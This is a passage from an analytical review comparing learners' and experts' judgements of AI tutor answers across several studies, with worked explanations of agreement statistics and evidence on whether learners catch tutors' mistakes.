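Coyne and colleagues also compared students' ratings with experts' grades of the same answers, which were automatic comments on English essays. Four teachers, each with at least nine years' experience, gave an average of 4.12 out of 5 to comments that students had liked, 3.83 to those they had disliked and 4.04 to those they had opened but not rated. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.06). Likes and dislikes were also not significantly related to the teachers' judgements on yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the comment was factually correct.

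Coyne and colleagues conclude that students and teachers were measuring fundamentally different things. They may be right, but the test was weak because students disliked only 45 comments in the whole course and teachers thought well of most of what they read, which left little variation in which to detect agreement. Teachers also scored liked comments higher than disliked ones, as one would expect if the two groups agreed a little. The evidence on likes is stronger, and it shows that they were almost no guide to the teachers' opinion. Liked comments scored only 0.08 higher than those that students had opened but not rated.

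Students and teachers agreed more closely about which system wrote the better comments. Over the course, each student received comments from three systems in turn. Two used a language model to write the comments, and the third filled in fixed templates. Both groups rated the templates lowest, the teachers by a wide margin. In the teachers' balanced sample, the language-model systems averaged 4.51 and 4.36 and the templates 3.14. Students liked 95% and 93% of the language-model comments they rated, and 90% of the template ones. Only 28% of the template comments in the teachers' sample explained what was wrong and why, but this seems to have bothered students very little.

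Learners and experts can agree about which tutor is better overall (system-level agreement) or about single answers (answer-level agreement). Answer-level agreement is much harder to reach, because system-level comparisons average over hundreds of answers, which smooths out disagreements about each one. Most other studies with both learners and experts as judges can only show system-level agreement.

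### Learners who were kinder than the experts

In Michigan, the experts rated answers more generously than the learners did, but the learners were more generous in the 610-student Calculus I course described in *AI Meets Mathematics Education*.

Five instructors graded an AI assistant's answers to 150 old student questions before it went live on a course forum, and they judged 75% of the answers fully correct. The assistant began answering new questions in autumn 2025 and had answered 569 from 154 students by late November. The course instructor reviewed the answers and left 26% as they were, edited 1%, added a comment to 28% and deleted 45%. Of the 105 surveyed students who had asked about course content, 72% agreed that the answers were helpful.

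The students and the instructor probably disagreed less than these figures make it seem. The instructor said that deleted answers were usually not factually wrong. More often they were too complicated or answered a different question from the one the student meant. The students were rating the assistant in general, on a forum where the instructor had removed nearly half of its answers and added to many others, so some of the help they approved of was the instructor's.

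Students can judge better than instructors whether an answer matched their intention, such as getting an explanation, a hint or a check of a result, because instructors have to guess that intention from the wording of the question. The five instructors judged that 45% of the test answers fully matched the student's intention, while 81% of the surveyed students said that the live answers matched it well or perfectly. Part of the gap may also come from real improvement in the answers, because the developers added separate instructions for different types of question during the semester.

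Students on the forum could "like" an answer, and they liked 22% of the answers that the instructor kept. *AI Meets Mathematics Education* doesn't report the percentage for deleted answers, so we can't directly test whether students' likes agreed with the instructor's decisions. If students liked deleted answers just as often, their likes would have been no help in deciding what to delete.

The design of the tutors may explain why experts were more generous than learners in one course and harsher in another. The Michigan tutor gave a sentence or two and withheld the solution, which teachers tend to like and stuck students often don't. The calculus assistant tended to explain at length, which can suit a student who is lost, but the instructors thought it was too much for someone who only wanted a hint. If this explanation is right, neither group is more lenient by nature, and a course team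 can't correct for leniency by adding a fixed amount to one group's scores. Two courses are too few to settle it, and they also differed in subject and in how they collected ratings.

The gap was smaller in a graduate biological chemistry course at the University of Pennsylvania. *Large Language Models for Education* (Perez, Shimogawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a nine-week trial of an assistant, later called TAsk, that used the course materials to answer students' questions by email. The researchers chose 50 representative questions from the 233 exchanges, and five current and former graduate students with teaching experience wrote their own answers. Graders with a background in the subject scored both sets without knowing which were the AI's. The AI averaged 4.7 out of 5 for correctness and 4.5 for understanding what the student wanted, while the humans averaged 4.5 and 4.2. The journal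 version (Perez, Shimogawa and Chang, 2026) adds that human assistants were still better at fitting answers to the course.

Fourteen of the 17 students who completed the exit survey had used the assistant, and they generally thought its answers were correct, but the graders found some faults. For instance, when asked about extracellular sensors, the system retrieved an unhelpful document and explained unrelated concepts. Perez and colleagues take this difference as a sign that students could not always spot an incorrect answer. The survey can't establish that, because students can consider nine weeks of answers generally correct without contradicting graders who gave them 4.7 and found a few errors. The students who completed the survey may also never have received the faulty answers, since five of the 19 users had asked two thirds of the questions.

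### Differences that appear only side by side

Mahinpei and colleagues found that experts preferred AI-assisted homework feedback, although students rated it about as useful as feedback written without AI. In their machine learning course at Princeton, software randomly chose which submissions came with an AI draft of the feedback, which the teaching assistant could send, edit or ignore. Students rated the feedback's usefulness at an average of 3.48 out of 5 when there had been a draft and 3.47 when there had not. With 468 ratings, a true difference of more than about 0.13 points either way is unlikely. But when three course experts compared 105 pairs of comments, they preferred the one from the AI-assisted group in 65 pairs and the other in 4, with no preference in 36.

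Of the experts' 65 preferences, 55 were mild, and the experts nearly always gave the same reason, that the feedback was more specific. A student who reads one comment about their own homework has nothing to compare it with, and a mild difference may not be enough to move a rating from 3 to 4. So the disagreement may not mean that experts see quality students miss. The assistants also used the draft in only about 54% of the feedback they sent when one was available, which weakened the contrast.

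An older study, *LLM-Generated Tips Rival Expert-Created Tips in Helping Students Answer Quantum-Computing Questions* (Krupp, Bley and colleagues, 2024), suggests that the side-by-side format can itself produce such a gap. It used four multiple-choice questions, each with one tip from a lecturer and one from GPT-4. In the first experiment, 46 people, nearly all of them attending a winter school, answered the questions with one tip per question and rated the lecturers' tips and GPT-4's about equally helpful. In the second, 13 educators and 10 students saw both tips for every question, without being told who wrote them, and rated GPT-4's clearly more helpful. The tips were the same, but the raters in the second experiment could compare them directly. Another possible explanation is that the first experiment compared two separate groups of people, whose own differences could have hidden a difference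 between the tips.

In the second experiment, learners and experts rated the same answers. Educators and students agreed that GPT-4's tips were more helpful and pointed better to the relevant concepts, and that the two sets of tips were about equally correct. But educators thought GPT-4's tips gave away considerably more of the answer, while students saw only a slight difference. Krupp and colleagues attribute this difference to the educators' teaching experience. GPT-4's tips were also about four times as long, averaging 150 words compared with 39 for the other set.

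The comparison is limited because it covered only eight tips, and Krupp and colleagues made it by looking at plots, without a statistical test. The students could also see the correct answers, so they were judging tips for a problem they no longer had to solve. Their position was closer to a grader's than to that of the Michigan students, who were stuck when they asked.

### Equal averages can hide disagreement

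Jurenka and colleagues collected judgements from both learners and experts in 2024, when Google was developing LearnLM-Tutor, a version of its Gemini 1.0 model with extra training in tutoring. Learners chose an academic video, spent 45 minutes discussing it with either LearnLM-Tutor or ordinary Gemini 1.0, and then answered seven questions about the tutor. LearnLM-Tutor scored higher on most questions, but the difference was statistically significant for only one, how confident learners felt about independently applying what they had learnt.

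Teachers then read the same conversations. For each of the tutor's turns, they decided which of nine teaching moves the situation called for and whether the tutor had made them. Like the learners, they favoured LearnLM-Tutor overall, and the difference was significant for how well it kept learners engaged. But Jurenka and colleagues compared the two tutors' average scores and did not report whether learners and teachers liked the same conversations.

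The same paper reports an even closer match, from a trial in which the tutors quizzed people on a topic. Raters without teaching expertise talked to both tutors and preferred LearnLM-Tutor to Gemini by 2.13 to 1. Teaching specialists who read those conversations preferred it by 2.11 to 1. We can't tell from these ratios how often the two groups agreed about the same pair of conversations. Leaving ties aside, each group chose LearnLM-Tutor in about 68 of every 100 pairs. If both groups chose it in the same 68 pairs, they agreed on all 100. If they never preferred Gemini in the same pair, they agreed on only 36. If their choices were unrelated, they would have agreed on about 56.

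The ratios may be enough for a school choosing between two tutors, but a teacher who wants to know whether a thumbs up means that a particular answer is sound needs the pair-by-pair figures.

### How few studies compare like with like

A direct comparison requires a learner's rating and an expert's grade of the same answer, and a published statistic relating the two. Ideally, the learner who rated the answer also asked the question.

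| Study | Did both groups judge the same answers? | How the judgements compared |
|---|---|---|
| Phung and colleagues | Yes, 139 hints, rated by the students who asked for them | Experts kinder |
| Coyne and colleagues | Yes, comments on the students' own essays | Little sign of agreement, with few dislikes to go on |
| Krupp and colleagues | Yes, eight tips, but the students already had the answers | Similar, except on giving the answer away |
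| Jurenka and colleagues | Yes, but the published comparison is between tutors | Both preferred LearnLM-Tutor |
| *AI Meets Mathematics Education* | Only in part, since the survey asked about the assistant in general | Learners kinder |
| Perez and colleagues | No, a general survey against grades for 50 answers | Both favourable |
| Mahinpei and colleagues | Not matched comment by comment | Experts saw a difference and students did not |

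Only the studies by Phung and colleagues and by Coyne and colleagues meet the full standard, and only Phung and colleagues published a table showing what each group approved. The best single figure for answer-level agreement, 65%, therefore comes from 34 volunteers in one programming course, who rated hints from a model that is now several generations old. The model's age matters less here than it would in a study of how good AI tutors are, because the way people judge hints probably changes more slowly than the hints do. But if a newer tutor makes fewer mistakes, learners and experts will have fewer bad hints to agree in rejecting, so the 65% may not apply to it.

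### Exercises written by students, and the number of raters

Well before AI tutors existed, researchers were asking whether students can judge teaching material. On PeerWise, a website from 2008, students write multiple-choice questions for each other. *RiPLE* (2017) describes how classmates who answer a question can also rate its quality and difficulty. Students stay anonymous to one another, which *Learnersourcing in the Age of AI* (2023) connects with reducing bias. RiPPLE, a later platform, adds a button for reporting inappropriate or incorrect questions, which moderators can then edit or delete, according to *Recommendation in Personalised Peer-Learning Environments* (2017).

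*RiPPLE* (2019) cites work by Whitehill, Aguerrebere and Hylak suggesting that the opinions of non-experts may identify good learning resources accurately. Accuracy improves if an algorithm estimates and accounts for each rater's reliability. Students may also have an advantage as authors of such resources, because they remember misconceptions that experts may have forgotten ever having.

Other evidence from these platforms concerns what students write, not how they rate it. *Assessing the quality of a student-generated question repository* (2013) applied a rubric to physics questions on PeerWise. More than 95% of the sampled questions included an explanation of the answer, and about two thirds had one that was good or excellent. This shows that students can write decent material, which is a different skill from recognising it.

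How much should agreement with experts improve as more students rate the same item? None of the AI tutor studies above measured this, but the arithmetic is simple if the students are interchangeable. Let *c* be the correlation between one student's ratings and the expert's grades, and *r* the correlation between two students' ratings. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average rating of *n* students then has this correlation with the expert's grades:

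correlation = *c*√*n* ÷ √(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Suppose that one student's ratings correlate with the expert's at *c* = 0.3 and with another student's at *r* = 0.2. The average of five students' ratings then correlates with the expert's at 0.50 and the average of twenty at 0.61, so most of the gain comes from the first few students. Adding more students can't raise the correlation above *c*/√*r*, which is 0.67 here.

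The ceiling is much lower when students share a mistake. With the false definition of the p-value, students might agree with each other fairly well (*r* = 0.4) but hardly at all with the lecturer (*c* = 0.1). Averaging a hundred students' ratings would then raise the correlation with the lecturer's only from 0.10 to 0.16.

AI tutors mostly can't use this remedy. Hundreds of students may answer the same PeerWise question, but except on a public forum, an AI tutor usually writes each answer for one person, who is the only one to rate it. A course team could show saved answers to other students and average their ratings, but those students might miss problems that affected the person who asked. For example, students who had never had trouble merging spreadsheets would probably have found nothing wrong with the hint about the file path.

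## What does an agreement figure such as 65% mean?

The Michigan students and experts would have agreed about more than half of the hints even if their judgements had been unrelated, because both groups approved of most of them. Cohen's kappa is the usual measure of how far agreement exceeds that level:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

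### Kappa for the 139 hints

Both groups approved of 68 hints and both rejected 23. Experts alone approved of 37, and students alone approved of 11. Kappa then takes five steps:

1. The groups agreed about 68 + 23 = 91 of the 139 hints, or 65.5%.
2. If their ratings were unrelated, both would approve of 79/139 × 105/139 = 42.9% of the hints.
3. Both would reject 60/139 × 34/139 = 10.6%.
4. Chance agreement is therefore 53.5%.
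5. Kappa is (0.655 − 0.535) ÷ (1 − 0.535), or about 0.26.

On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the students and experts scored about 0.25. The estimate is rough because there were so few hints, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.4.

Verbal labels for kappa don't help much. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) calls a kappa of 0.29 "fair", following the scale in Landis and Koch (1977). Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) cite the same paper in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* but treat any kappa below 0.4 as a sign of discordance, so the Michigan result could be called either fair or discordant.

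Kappa could not have reached 1 in Michigan, because the experts approved of 26 more hints than the students did. Even if the experts had approved of every hint the students liked, those 26 would still have been mismatches, so agreement would have been 113 out of 139 (81%) and kappa about 0.60. Some researchers divide the observed kappa by this maximum, which here gives 0.43. The result helps to judge whether the two groups favoured the same hints, but it leaves out the difference in their standards, which may be what a course team wants to know about.

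### Are the ratings related, and is one group more generous?

A chi-square test of independence shows whether students were more likely to approve of hints that experts approved of. It compares each count in the table with the count we would expect from unrelated ratings:

chi-square = sum of (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

For example, if the ratings were unrelated, we would expect both groups to approve of 59.7 hints, and they approved of 68. Over all four counts, the sum is about 11.0. Unrelated ratings would produce a sum that large about once in 1,000 tries, so the ratings were almost certainly related.

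McNemar's test shows whether one group approves more often than the other. As Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) explain in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, the standard version uses only the mismatches:

McNemar's chi-square = (37 − 11)² ÷ (37 + 11) = 14.1

If the two groups were equally generous, a value that large would occur about twice in 10,000 tries. If the mismatches had split 24 to 24, the value would have been 0, even though the groups would still have disagreed about 48 hints. McNemar's test therefore can't show whether two groups agree about individual answers.

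Phung and colleagues report that students' and experts' ratings differed significantly by a chi-square test (p ≤ 0.001), but don't say whether it was a test of independence or McNemar's test. Both would give a p-value that small, but only McNemar's test shows that the experts were more generous. A significant result from the test of independence is evidence that the ratings were related.

For small samples, the choice of version of McNemar's test can also affect whether a result is significant. Fagerland and colleagues give a medical example with 7 mismatches in one direction and 1 in the other. The standard version gives p = 0.034 and the exact version gives p = 0.070, so the result is significant at the usual 5% level only with the standard version. They recommend the standard version or a compromise called mid-p, because the exact version misses too many real differences.

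Both Michigan results overstate certainty because the 139 ratings came from only 34 students. A common rough adjustment estimates how many independent ratings the data are worth:

effective number = ratings ÷ (1 + (ratings per student − 1) × correlation between one student's ratings)

The students gave about 4.1 ratings each. If ratings from the same student correlated at 0.2, the 139 ratings would carry about as much information as 86 independent ones. The two test statistics would shrink in proportion, to 6.8 for the test of independence and 8.7 for McNemar's test. At a correlation of 0.5 they would be 4.3 and 5.5, still above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. This adjustment assumes that students gave similar numbers of ratings, and it would need to be larger if a few students gave most of them. Both conclusions would probably still hold, but the evidence for them would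 be much weaker than the original p-values suggest.

Researchers who have each student's own counts can use a better test. Melnikova, Wu and colleagues (2013) had the same problem in *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, which compared cancer patients' answers to dozens of questions with their relatives' answers. They used a version of McNemar's test that first calculates one net difference for each patient and relative. In a hint study, that would be the share of a student's hints that only the experts liked, minus the share that only the student liked, so a student with twelve hints would count no more than a student with one.

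### Why kappa collapses when nearly everything passes

Suppose that a learner and an expert each approve of 95 out of 100 answers and both approve of 90. Each rejects five answers that the other approves, so they agree 90% of the time. But chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, use the same numbers to illustrate what statisticians call the kappa paradox. It also occurs in real data. Zec and colleagues had three people classify 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or whole communities. Nearly all the trials randomised individuals, and the raters agreed 84% of the time, but kappa was only 0.04. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* reports 95.1% agreement in a comparison of failures by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models,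 but 93.0% would be expected by chance. Kappa was 0.29, almost the same as in Michigan, where raw agreement was 30 points lower.

Zec and colleagues recommend replacing kappa with a measure called AC1, which makes a much smaller correction for chance agreement when one verdict dominates. For the invented 100 answers, AC1 is 0.89, which is a fair description if the team wants to know how often the two verdicts match. It would be badly misleading for a team that hopes to find bad answers by reading the ones learners reject, because the expert liked every answer the learner rejected. Kappa, at −0.05, is the better measure for that purpose.

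A better remedy is to report agreement about approvals and rejections separately, as Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed in 1990:

agreement on approvals = 2 × both approve ÷ (learner approvals + expert approvals)

agreement on rejections = 2 × both reject ÷ (learner rejections + expert rejections)

In the invented case these are 95% and 0%. For the Michigan hints they are 74% and 49%.

The problem grows as AI tutors become more accurate. Imagine that learners and experts never change. Each group approves of 90% of sound answers and 30% of faulty ones, and neither is influenced by the other. Only the tutor improves:

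| Sound answers | Approved by each group | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 70% | 0.38 |
| 80% | 78% | 77% | 0.34 |
| 95% | 87% | 81% | 0.15 |
| 99% | 89% | 82% | 0.04 |

Learners are exactly as good at recognising a faulty answer as before, but there are fewer faulty answers to recognise. This raises agreement and lowers kappa, so a reader might conclude from the agreement column alone that learners had become better judges, or from kappa alone that they had become much worse. It is therefore risky to compare kappas from tutors of different quality, or from the same course in different years.

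Kappa can also rise when the gap between two raters' approval rates widens. Shankar and Bangdiwala compare tables in which two raters agree on about 60 of 100 items. When one rater approves of 70 items and the other of 60, kappa is 0.13. When one approves of only 30 and the other still approves of 60, kappa is 0.26, because less agreement is expected by chance. Reports of kappa should therefore include both approval rates.

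### Scores, several raters and rankings

Ordinary kappa treats all mismatches alike. On a scale from 1 to 5, a learner's 5 against an expert's 4 counts as the same failure as a 5 against a 1. Weighted kappa counts near misses less heavily:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement ÷ weighted disagreement expected by chance)

A two-point gap counts twice as much as a one-point gap with linear weights and four times as much with quadratic weights.

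The choice of weights can change kappa a great deal. Suppose a learner and an expert each rate whether 90 answers were clear, and each gives 30 ratings of "no", 30 of "partly" and 30 of "yes". They match on 50 answers and differ by one step on the other 40. Ordinary kappa is 0.33, linear weighted kappa is 0.50 and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.67. All three are correct, but readers cannot compare a study's "weighted kappa" with other results unless the study names the weights. Quadratic weights suit scales on which a one-point gap hardly matters, as is often the case for general usefulness. They suit a safety check poorly if "partly" means that the answer contained a dangerous mistake.

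Weighted kappa also works poorly when nearly all scores are high. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two people scored software-generated summaries of legal reasoning and gave almost everything a 4 or 5. On one criterion both gave a 5 every time, so weighted kappa was undefined despite their complete agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha is useful when there are more than two raters or when different people rated different answers, as usually happens with learner ratings. It too is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it has versions for categories, ordered scores and measurements. A team should calculate it separately for learners and for experts, because a low alpha for everyone together could mean that learners disagree with experts or with one another, and these problems would need different remedies.

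Even within one group, alpha is an average that can cover items on which raters agree to very different degrees. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) sorted the items in three collections of human ratings by how far the raters agreed. The share of items with low consensus ranged from 3% to 50% across the collections. Similarly, raters in a tutor evaluation might reach an acceptable overall alpha while agreeing almost unanimously about factual answers but openly disagreeing about how much a hint should reveal.

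Rank correlation shows whether two raters put answers in the same order. Kendall's tau, for instance, compares every possible pair of answers:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose a learner scores three answers 5, 4 and 3, and a stricter expert scores them 4, 3 and 2. They never give the same score, but tau is 1 because they agree about the order. Rank correlation is therefore good for deciding which answers to improve first but poor for deciding how many are good enough. Unlike kappa, it also works when learners and experts use different scales.

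An AI grader can rank answers in much the same order as people do and still give them different scores. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 AI models as graders. Of these, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those 36 also matched people well enough on kappa, which measures agreement on exact scores.

### How noisy ratings weaken a correlation

A learner's rating depends partly on mood and luck, and an expert's grade partly on which expert graded the answer. This noise pulls the correlation between the two towards 0, even if learners and experts value the same things. The reliability of a set of ratings is the share of their variation that is not noise. If it is 0.3, 30% of the variation reflects lasting differences between the answers, and the rest would change if the answers were rated again.

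Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(learner reliability × expert reliability)

Suppose learner ratings and expert grades correlate at 0.25, with reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.6. The square root of 0.3 × 0.6 is 0.42, so the correlation corrected for noise is 0.25 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.59. Ratings this noisy would correlate at only 0.42 on average even if the two groups' underlying judgements agreed perfectly, so 0.25 indicates much closer agreement than it would if the maximum were 1.

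Averaging several raters removes some of the noise instead of only estimating its effect. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much the reliability improves with *k* raters:

reliability of the average = *k* × reliability of one ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × reliability of one)

Five learners with a reliability of 0.3 each would have a combined reliability of 0.68, and two experts with 0.6 each would have 0.75. The expected correlation between the two averages is then 0.59 × √(0.68 × 0.75), or 0.42, up from 0.25 for one learner and one expert, even though the individual raters are no more reliable. To reach a reliability of 0.8, the team would need ten of these learners but only three of these experts. The formula assumes that raters judge independently, so it overstates the gain if they copy each other.

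A common way of estimating reliability tends to underestimate it, which makes the corrected correlation too high (Ellis, 2012, *A standard for test reliability in group research*). If the learners' true reliability in the example were 0.5, the corrected correlation would be 0.46 instead of 0.59. The correction is also unstable when reliability is low. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, simulated psychological tests whose true correlation was 0.80. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% were above 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

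The reliabilities are estimates, and the usual confidence interval for the corrected correlation doesn't account for their uncertainty. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (Moss, 2026) gives an example in which the observed correlation is 0.6, both reliabilities are 0.5, and each figure is estimated from 100 people. The usual interval starts at 0.95, but one that allows for uncertain reliabilities starts at 0.84. A tutor study with 34 students would have even more reason to report the wider interval.

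Spearman's correction also assumes that learners' errors are unrelated to experts' errors. If a confident tone impresses both groups, their ratings will rise together on confident answers, whether or not those answers are good. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020) describes how such shared errors create correlation by themselves. The correction would then raise a figure that was already too high.

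A more basic problem for AI tutors is that the formulas treat raters as interchangeable. Ellis gives the example of parents who rate their own child's behaviour. A researcher can't add more parents like them, so it is pointless to calculate how reliable five would be. Similarly, only one learner asked the question, and the formulas would count that learner's particular difficulty as noise. The corrected 0.59 estimates how well the views of a very large class would match those of a very large panel of experts. For a teacher looking at one thumbs up, the relevant figure is still 0.25.

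### Agreement about answers and agreement about tutors

Learners and experts can rank tutors in the same order while agreeing about single answers no more than chance would produce. In this invented example, three tutors give 100 answers each:

| Tutor | Learners approve | Experts approve | Both approve | Both reject | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 56 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 70 | 50 | 35 | 15 | 0 |
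| C | 60 | 30 | 18 | 28 | 0 |

Both groups prefer A to B and B to C, so the correlation between their rankings of the tutors is 1. But for each tutor, experts approve of the same share of the answers learners liked as of those they disliked. For A, experts approve of 56 of the 80 liked answers and 14 of the 20 disliked ones, which is 70% of each. Even if we pool all 300 answers, kappa is only 0.05.

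This could happen if learners care mostly about clarity and experts mostly about accuracy, and tutor A is both the clearest and the most accurate. The matching rankings wouldn't mean that the groups value the same thing. If A's developer then made it clearer but less accurate, learners might rate it higher and experts lower.

*Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives the usual formulas for the two levels. In terms of tutors, they are:

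answer-level correlation = average, over all questions, of the correlation between learners' and experts' scores for the tutors' answers to that question

system-level correlation = correlation between the tutors' average learner scores and their average expert scores

The answer-level formula works only if every tutor answers the same questions. If a course has only one tutor, a team can instead calculate kappa or a correlation across that tutor's answers.

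Agreement can be much higher for whole systems than for single outputs. *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022) compared people's scores with those of programs that judge whether a rewritten sentence has the right formality. The correlations were 0.93 to 0.97 across eight systems, but only 0.33 to 0.42 across 640 single sentences. The two sets used different kinds of correlation, which probably accounts for part of the difference but not most of it.

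Averaging removes noise but not bias, so system-level agreement can still be poor. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five AI models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which a user had already voted. All five had low agreement with the votes, with kappas from 0.05 to 0.30. Han and Kim then used the same judgements to rank nine chatbots. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's ranking was close to the users' ranking, with a tau of 0.89, but GPT-6 Luna's tau was only 0.17. Luna favoured Anthropic's chatbots much more than the users did, and collecting more judgements would not have corrected this. A group of teachers who all favour one style of explanation could bias a ranking in the same way.

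A high system-level correlation also means little when there are few systems. Two random rankings of three tutors will be identical one time in six. Even with nine chatbots, Han and Kim could not tell from the rank correlation alone whether a judge disagreed with users randomly or systematically. Northcutt and colleagues also compare tutors at the system level in StudentBench, using one average for each tutor.

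Agreement is also easier to reach on a very good tutor and a very bad one than on two similar tutors. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) examined ROUGE, a program that scores a summary by its overlap with a reference text. ROUGE's correlation with human judgements fell to nearly 0 when the study compared only systems whose scores were as close as those researchers usually have to choose between. A school choosing between two good tutors usually faces a similarly close comparison, so it should not rely on a correlation that is high mostly because a much worse tutor was included.

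## Can learners tell when an AI tutor is wrong?

Beginners miss most of an AI tutor's mistakes, even when researchers pay them to report errors. People who have already studied the material can do much better. A thumbs up alone doesn't show whether the learner would have approved a false answer too. To find out, researchers have to know which answers are wrong, so many plant the errors themselves.

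### Planted errors in a statistics lesson

For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic a learner was studying. The 177 participants, college students and other adults, worked through practice problems in an online lesson and could ask the chatbot for help, read an online textbook or search the web. Every reply had a button for reporting a problem, and participants could earn a small bonus for reporting, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025).

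Participants reported only about 15% of the chatbot's errors. On the practice problems, those who encountered errors got 25 to 30% right, compared with 60 to 66% for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

Some participants may have noticed an error without reporting it, but this can't explain most of the missing reports. Participants who recognized the errors would have ignored them, and their practice scores would not have dropped. The study was a quasi-experiment, so participants were not assigned entirely at random to see errors, and other differences between the groups may account for part of the gap in scores. Undetected errors also lowered participants' confidence in their ability to learn the subject, perhaps because they blamed themselves for the wrong answers.

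When Li and colleagues asked people how they had judged the replies, some said they had compared them with what they already knew and checked further only if the two conflicted. This works for people who know the subject, but a beginner may know nothing that conflicts with a false answer, and a beginner with a misconception may even take the answer as confirmation. The student with the false definition of a p-value, for example, could have found the right one in a textbook but had no reason to look. Other participants in the study assumed that the chatbot knew more than they did, and its fluent, confident style encouraged this. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors.

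People with little experience of chatbots and people whose first language was not English were less likely to report errors. In a course with many international students, error reports could therefore make the tutor look more accurate than it is. Women and people with less prior knowledge of statistics had larger drops in their practice scores.

### Feedback that was wrong every time

*When LLMs Hallucinate*, by Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in which wrong feedback did not stop people learning. In the trial, 252 learners solved twelve mathematics problems on a tutoring platform. One group received accurate feedback written by a language model, a second received feedback that contained errors half of the time, a third received feedback that always contained errors, and a fourth received no feedback.

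The more errors the feedback contained, the less accurate learners judged it to be. Learners who had scored higher on the pre-test were better at recognising wrong feedback. Yet the group whose feedback was always wrong improved significantly more between the pre-test and the post-test than the group with no feedback, as did the group with accurate feedback.

Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners noticed the errors, spent longer on the feedback and so thought harder about the mathematics. The group given only wrong feedback did spend more time than the group given none, and reported more confusion. The explanation is plausible, but the trial can't separate the benefit of spotting an error from the benefit of spending longer on a problem. The gains may also be narrow, because the tests used only two identical questions per lesson.

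The group with errors in half of its feedback was the most like students using a real AI tutor, which is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. *When LLMs Hallucinate* reports significant gains for the other two feedback groups but not for this one. This difference doesn't prove that mixed feedback is worse, because each group had only about 63 people if the groups were equal in size. The summary is also inconsistent about whether learners found the all-wrong feedback more or less useful than accurate feedback. The trial is therefore better evidence about judgements of accuracy than about ratings of usefulness, which are closer to what a thumbs up usually records.

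### Why learners caught errors in one study and missed them in the other

The number of errors may explain part of the difference. A learner whose feedback is wrong twelve times out of twelve can conclude that the source is bad without finding the error in each comment, but a learner who gets mostly sound replies has good reason to trust the next one. If so, learners will become less watchful as tutors improve.

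Learners can also check some kinds of answer more easily than others. If a tutor says that the solution of 3*x* + 2 = 11 is *x* = 4, a student can put 4 back into the equation and get 14 instead of 11. To catch a false definition in statistics, the student has to look it up, and Li's participants seldom saw a reason to do that.

Steinbach and colleagues asked learners how accurate the feedback was, which invites doubt, while Li's participants had to become suspicious on their own before they pressed the button. Nobody has varied the number of errors, the ease of checking and the wording of the question in one experiment, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

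Programming students can check an answer by running the code, but they also have to understand the result. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a student who still got an error message after a chatbot said it had fixed the error. The student could not understand the message and had no guidance on what the mistake was. Another student asked a chatbot to repair faulty code from an exercise. After several failed attempts, the chatbot claimed that the code had no faults and that the exercise therefore had no solution.

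### Engineering students who caught nearly all the errors

In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 engineering students four physics solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Two were right and two were wrong, and each came with a short justification. The students judged whether each solution was correct and said how confident they were.

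| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions (76 judgements) | 6 (8%) | 70 (92%) |
| Right solutions (76 judgements) | 60 (79%) | 16 (21%) |

These students were far better at catching errors than Li's participants, but they had a much easier task. All had taken or were taking a relevant course. They had just answered a question about how well they could detect AI errors, so they knew to look for errors. Half of the solutions were wrong, and the students weren't relying on them to finish their homework.

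The 16 rejections of right solutions show that students who are on guard against errors also reject some correct work. The share of errors caught is therefore a poor measure of judgment on its own, because a student who rejected everything would catch every error. The engineering students could tell right from wrong, since they accepted 79% of the right solutions and only 8% of the wrong ones.

Deutsch and Oca also report that students who used AI more often were worse at detecting errors. But their score counted correct judgments on all four tasks, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of correct solutions. Frequent users may therefore have been too suspicious rather than too trusting. That would reconcile the result with Li and colleagues' finding that people with more chatbot experience reported more errors.

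Asking the chatbot again would not have been a reliable check. Deutsch and Oca asked GPT-5.1 each physics question a hundred times, and on the two questions with wrong solutions in the survey, it chose the same wrong answer in most attempts. A student who takes a repeated answer as confirmation would become more confident in the mistake.

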